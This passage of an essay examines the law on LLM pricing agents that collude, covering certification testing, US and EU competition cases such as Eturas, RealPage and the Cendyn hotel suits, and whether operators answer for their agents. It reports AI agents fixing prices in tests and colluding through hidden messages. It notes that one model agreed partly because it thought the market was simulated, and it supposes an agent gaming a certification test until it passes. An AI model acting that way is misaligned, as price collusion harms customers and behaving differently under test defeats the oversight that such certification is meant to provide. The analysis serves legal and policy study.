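In *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, Ghaemi proposes that independent bodies certify agents for high-risk markets after testing them in simulations that a regulator controls. The tests would include known forms of collusion, such as hidden messages. Idowu and colleagues suggest a gradual version, in which agents move from simulations to small real-world trials and then to full deployment.

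An agent's behaviour depends on its rivals, so testing it alone isn't enough to show that it won't collude. Four models can fill a four-seller market in 35 different combinations, of which Lee tested 11. With 20 models there are 8,855 combinations, even if the instructions never vary. A modest number of tests can also miss collusion, since an agent that colludes in 14% of markets has about a 5% chance of completing 20 tests without colluding.

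Some agents might also behave differently in a test than in a real market. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed to fix prices partly because it believed the market was simulated, so a test would overstate its tendency to collude. But an agent that recognized a certification test could compete only until it passed.

Ghaemi suggests penalizing agents that charge significantly more than marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. But in the two-seller market above, the price is 47% above marginal cost even when the sellers compete, so a strict version of this rule would penalize agents that don't collude.

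A certificate would have to cover the instructions as well as the model, because switching from the undercutting wording to the profit wording alone raised Garra's average price from 1.40 to 1.73. A vendor that sells one fixed pricing agent to thousands of shops could spread the cost of retesting among them, but a small shop that writes its own instructions might have to pay for a new test whenever it changed them.

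## When competition law counts coordination as an agreement

Certification and the other rules above would apply whether or not agents had agreed on anything, but under ordinary competition law a high price alone is usually not illegal. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the EU treaty covers agreements and also "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing, without reaching an agreement. A firm that watches its rivals and independently decides to charge what they charge generally breaks neither rule, even if customers pay the monopoly price.

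American courts can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, but they require more than parallel prices. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a case about hotel prices, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit listed three kinds of additional evidence, called "plus factors": a motive to conspire, conduct against the firm's own interest, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as exchanged assurances. The first two are weak evidence in a market with few sellers, where each may avoid cutting prices simply because it expects the others to match the cut.

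The American lawyer Donald Turner gave the classic defence of this gap in 1962, arguing that a court can't sensibly order a seller to set prices while ignoring how its rivals will respond. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that sellers who keep prices high through a mutual understanding have in effect agreed, and that the law should apply to them. Courts have mostly sided with Turner. Pricing software weakens his argument, because a court could order a firm to use a program that doesn't see rivals' prices.

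Using software to carry out a cartel agreed between people raises no new legal question. In 2015, a man who sold posters on Amazon pleaded guilty in the United States to agreeing prices with competitors and writing code to carry out the agreement. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined a poster seller in a similar case the next year.

Competition law is hard to apply when agents collude without any human having agreed to anything. US courts look for a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme", and Harrington's two booksellers have neither, since each is unaware that the other uses a learning program. Harrington concluded that their collusion would not violate Section 1. The Third Circuit wrote that AI lets competitors coordinate prices "without ever communicating with each other", but the hotels in its case allegedly knew how their shared software worked.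 The main cases on shared pricing systems have also been disputes about what people knew.

### A discount cap on a booking platform

Eturas ran an online booking system for Lithuanian travel agencies. According to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, Eturas's director emailed the agencies asking them to vote on reducing their discounts, and some replied. The system's administrator then announced a 3% cap on discounts through the internal mailbox and changed the software to reduce larger discounts automatically. Agencies could still offer larger discounts, but only by taking extra steps for individual customers.

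The Lithuanian competition authority fined Eturas and 30 agencies without relying on evidence of direct meetings or messages between the agencies, as Siakka and Carloni point out. Some agencies objected. According to Cooley's *European Court Provides Guidance on Application of Antitrust Rules to IT Platforms* (2016), in at least some instances the authority had no evidence that the agency knew about the announcement.

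The EU Court of Justice ruled in January 2016 that sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency knew about it. An agency that knew could be presumed to have taken part in the collusion from the moment it found out, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas*. A&L Goodbody's *Competition Law in the Online Environment* explains that an agency could rebut the presumption by objecting clearly to the administrator or reporting the cap to the authorities, and perhaps by consistently giving larger discounts.

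Silence can therefore count as joining in, but only if the firm knew about the notice. A marketplace might send sellers the same notice, and each seller's agent might read it and keep discounts below 3% without any employee opening the mailbox. *Eturas* doesn't settle whether the agent's reading counts as the seller's knowledge. If that reading doesn't count, sellers have a reason not to read their agents' mail.

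### Landlords and RealPage

The US Justice Department accused the rent-software company RealPage and six landlords of agreeing to share confidential data and use the software to align rents. The alleged coordination involved people as well as software. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* describes features designed to limit rent cuts, and meetings where competing property managers shared sensitive information.

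No court decided whether RealPage had broken the law. The company accepted the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) without a trial or an admission of wrongdoing. The settlement bars RealPage from using competitors' current non-public data to set rents, and requires any non-public data used to train its models to be at least 12 months old. Baker McKenzie's *DOJ settles RealPage case* (2025) adds that RealPage can't give clients data more local than state level, and that it paid no financial penalty. A model can still learn from year-old leases how tenants respond to rents, but those leases reveal little about competitors' current rents.

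According to a July filing by the Justice Department (2026), the RealPage judgment has been entered. One of the landlords, LivCor, separately agreed to pay nine states $7 million, and a judge approved that deal in June, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). The federal settlement concerns non-public data, so a landlord's agent may still read and respond to advertised rents.

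### One program, two hotel cases

Two American appeals courts have ruled on similar claims by hotel guests about the same hotel software, sold by Cendyn. Both cases were at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. The Ninth Circuit ruled first, in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, and the Third Circuit ruled eleven months later.

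| | Las Vegas (*Gibson*) | Atlantic City (*Cornish-Adebiyi*) |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels adopted the software | 2004 to about 2014 | 2004 to 2018 |
| Data each hotel supplied | Non-public prices and occupancy | Non-public prices and occupancy |
| Software used one hotel's private data to price another's rooms | Not alleged | Alleged |
| Recommendations accepted, as the vendor reportedly claimed | 90% | 90% |
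| Claim that the hotels agreed among themselves | Dropped on appeal | Central to the case |
| Ruling | Dismissed, August 2025 | May proceed, July 2026 |

The Ninth Circuit reasoned that a software licence doesn't limit what a hotel may charge. It compared the hotels to competitors that hire the same market research firm. They all learn more about their customers, but each has as much reason as before to compete with the others. Without an agreement to adopt the software, a hotel would not break the law by adopting it knowing that rivals used it. The court added that its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information. It also left open whether a firm restrains trade by handing binding pricing decisions to a third party, which matters for AI agents because many would set prices without asking anyone.

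The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel’s Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* objected that the ruling exempts a class of agreements from the rule of reason, under which courts weigh a restraint's harm to competition against its benefits. The full Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case, and the Supreme Court declined to take it in April 2026.

The Atlantic City complaint alleged that each hotel knew the software used its rivals' private data and knew that the rivals understood this too. It also alleged that a hotel needed a special override to reject a recommended price, and that Cendyn scored hotels on how often they did so. Room rates rose while occupancy fell, even though casino-hotels have an added reason to fill rooms because guests gamble. The judges wrote that they could think of no explanation other than collusion.

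The hotels may also have learned that they had been selling rooms too cheaply. In *Gibson*, the plaintiffs complained of a similar shift from filling rooms to maximizing profit, and the Ninth Circuit said that a firm may lawfully make that choice. The Third Circuit did stress that it was drawing no conclusions about how the software works, and that the plaintiffs will face a higher burden later.

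A group supporting the hotels warned that the law could go too far, asking whether petrol stations would break it by using Excel with the same pricing formulas. The Third Circuit accepted the warning but replied that using identical spreadsheets doesn't combine competitors' confidential information. It borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). If a man named Bob isn't allowed to collect every competitor's confidential pricing plans and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably isn't allowed to either.

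Lawyers disagree about whether the two rulings conflict. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, see an arguable split that could interest the Supreme Court. Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas* attributes the different results to different allegations. That explanation is more convincing, given the Ninth Circuit's own remark about shared data. The Third Circuit refused the Atlantic City hotels' request to reconsider, Santoni (2026) reported on October 5 in *Casinos Lose Bid For 3rd Circ. Redo In Room-Pricing Suit*.

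The Justice Department supported the plaintiffs in both cases, under the Biden and Trump administrations. The department and the FTC have argued that using a common algorithm can be illegal even if competitors' final prices differ. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) describes another argument, that competitors can form an agreement by signing up in response to a vendor's invitation to act together, even if they have no direct contact with each other. *Gibson* makes that argument hard to win in the western states, at least where the vendor doesn't pool data.

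### New state laws

California and New York passed laws on shared pricing software in October 2025. California's AB 325, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices or other terms. It prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone into adopting the price it recommends. It also makes suits easier to start, because a plaintiff doesn't have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

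New York's law covers only rented homes and took effect in December 2025. It targets software that collects rent or lease information from two or more owners or managers, analyses it and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord can be liable for knowingly or recklessly following such recommendations, so a plaintiff doesn't have to prove a separate agreement between landlords. RealPage sued in November 2025 to block the law, arguing that it restricts speech.

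California's definition of a common pricing algorithm covers public data as well as confidential data. Two shops that each paste rivals' public prices into the same language model might both be using such an algorithm, although they would break the law only if they also conspired or coerced someone.

### Four cases involving agents

If the courier firms' agents only match each other's public prices, the firms have probably broken no law in the United States or the EU, even if the matching works like a cartel in an economics textbook, with punishment for undercutting. A firm that tells its agent to answer every price cut with a deeper one is still acting alone. The firms face more legal risk if their agents post future prices that nobody can yet pay, as the shipping companies did before the European Commission stopped them.

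Using the same language model is also unlikely to establish an agreement. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels* advises that sharing a tool is not by itself an antitrust concern, and that the risk depends on how the vendor uses each client's data. If a provider retrained its model on the couriers' private results, as in Cao and Hu's theory, the facts would start to resemble those alleged in Atlantic City. Holland & Knight (2026) sees courts converging on this distinction between pooled and unpooled data. But the couriers might not know about the retraining, and the Atlantic City ruling relied heavily on what the hotels knew. No court has decided whether a general warning in a provider's terms of service would be enough to establish that knowledge.

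Messages between agents come closest to the conduct that competition law already prohibits. If two human managers promised each other not to charge less than $2.15, an American court would condemn the agreement without asking whether it raised prices. Breaking that promise would be no defence, because prices are fixed when competitors agree on them, a rule the Third Circuit repeated from older cases. A human seller that undercut its own price floor, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, could therefore still be liable.

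It is unsettled whether two agents can form an agreement on behalf of operators that knew nothing about it. A proposal that the other agent ignores is not an agreement under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, though the FTC can pursue invitations to collude under a separate law. In Europe, *Eturas* suggests that an agent receiving such a proposal should object to it or report it, because silence may count against its operator.

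The couriers might instead give a price cutter bad ratings and stop sending it parcels. If they agreed to do this, it would be a boycott, and the 1914 ruling against the lumber retailers shows that a shared list can be enough evidence of one. A boycott meant to protect a fixed price would very likely be illegal. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court was more cautious about condemning expulsion from a buying cooperative, and asked whether the group had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. A rating system that decides which couriers get work might meet that test.

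Independent bad ratings are harder to classify. Refusing a profitable parcel looks like conduct against the courier's own interest, which is one of the plus factors. But if agents lose their own good ratings by dealing with the price cutter, refusing the parcel is in each courier's interest, whether or not they have agreed. The rating penalty that sustains the cartel would then also make the refusal weaker evidence of an agreement.

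### Whether operators should answer for their agents

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm like an employee or a consultant under the firm's direction, so the firm can't escape liability by blaming the software. American law has a similar rule for human employees. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), an appeals court upheld a company's antitrust conviction for the actions of a purchasing agent who had violated company policy and express instructions.

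There are good practical reasons to extend this rule to AI agents. The operator chooses the agent's goal, what it can see and whom it can write to. Customers control none of these and often can't tell they have been overcharged. If ignorance were a defence, the most careless operators would be the best protected from liability. When announcing the RealPage settlement, Assistant Attorney General Abigail Slater likewise said that competing companies must make independent pricing decisions as AI tools spread.

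The main objection is that an operator may be unable to predict what its agent will do. Fish and colleagues found that harmless-looking wording in prompts could push prices close to the monopoly level. An agent's price also depends on its rivals' software, so a firm could face damages because a competitor changed models. A firm that fears this might instruct its agent never to respond to competitors, which could prevent it from matching their price cuts.

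In *VM Remonts* (2016), the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case where an outside consultant had prepared bids for several competitors and used one bidder's figures to set the others' prices. The Court held that a firm is liable for an independent contractor's collusion only if the contractor actually worked under the firm's direction or control, the firm knew of the scheme and meant to contribute, or the firm could reasonably have foreseen the scheme and accepted the risk.

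An operator's liability therefore depends largely on whether its AI agent is more like an employee or a contractor. The Commission views it as like an employee, in which case foreseeability hardly matters. If it is more like a contractor, the operator's legal risk grows as evidence about agents' behavior accumulates. By late 2026, a firm that lets a profit-seeking agent exchange private messages with competitors would struggle to argue that a price-fixing deal was unforeseeable, because many models have made one in published tests. A firm whose agent only reads public prices can make that argument more easily, and usually hasn't broken the law anyway.

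A court could order a firm to change its agent without finding anyone at fault, provided the conduct itself was unlawful. But a criminal antitrust conviction requires proof of intent, as the US Supreme Court held in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978).

None of this applies to agents that keep prices high without an agreement. The OECD asked in *Algorithms and Collusion* (2017) whether the legal definition of agreement needed to change, and the CMA, in its 2018 working paper on pricing algorithms, considered shared software a more immediate risk than programs learning to collude by themselves. Harrington proposed banning pricing programs that reward high prices and punish cuts, and looking for that behaviour in the program rather than for a meeting of minds between managers. A firm would then need to know whether a program is illegal before deploying it, which would be hard to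 establish for a language model.
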